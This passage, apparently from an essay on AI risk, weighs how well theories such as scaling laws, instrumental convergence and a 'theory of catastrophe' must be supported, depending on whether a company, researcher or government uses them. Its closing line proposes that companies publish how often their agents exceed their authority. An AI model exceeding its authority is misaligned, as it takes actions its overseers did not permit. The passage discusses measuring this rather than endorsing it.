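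How many of the five criteria a theory must satisfy depends on what we want to do with it. A company choosing the size of its next network can use a scaling law without fully knowing why it holds. A researcher deciding what to test next can use the selection argument or instrumental convergence, since both suggest experiments. A government that wants to halt an industry needs a theory that meets more of the criteria, because a halt imposes large losses on people who may reasonably disagree. The theory of catastrophe has the most serious consequences of the five theories, and it is still unclear whether it does better than its rival.

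Companies could help answer this question by publishing how often their agents exceed their authority, along with the number and difficulty of the tasks the agents attempt.
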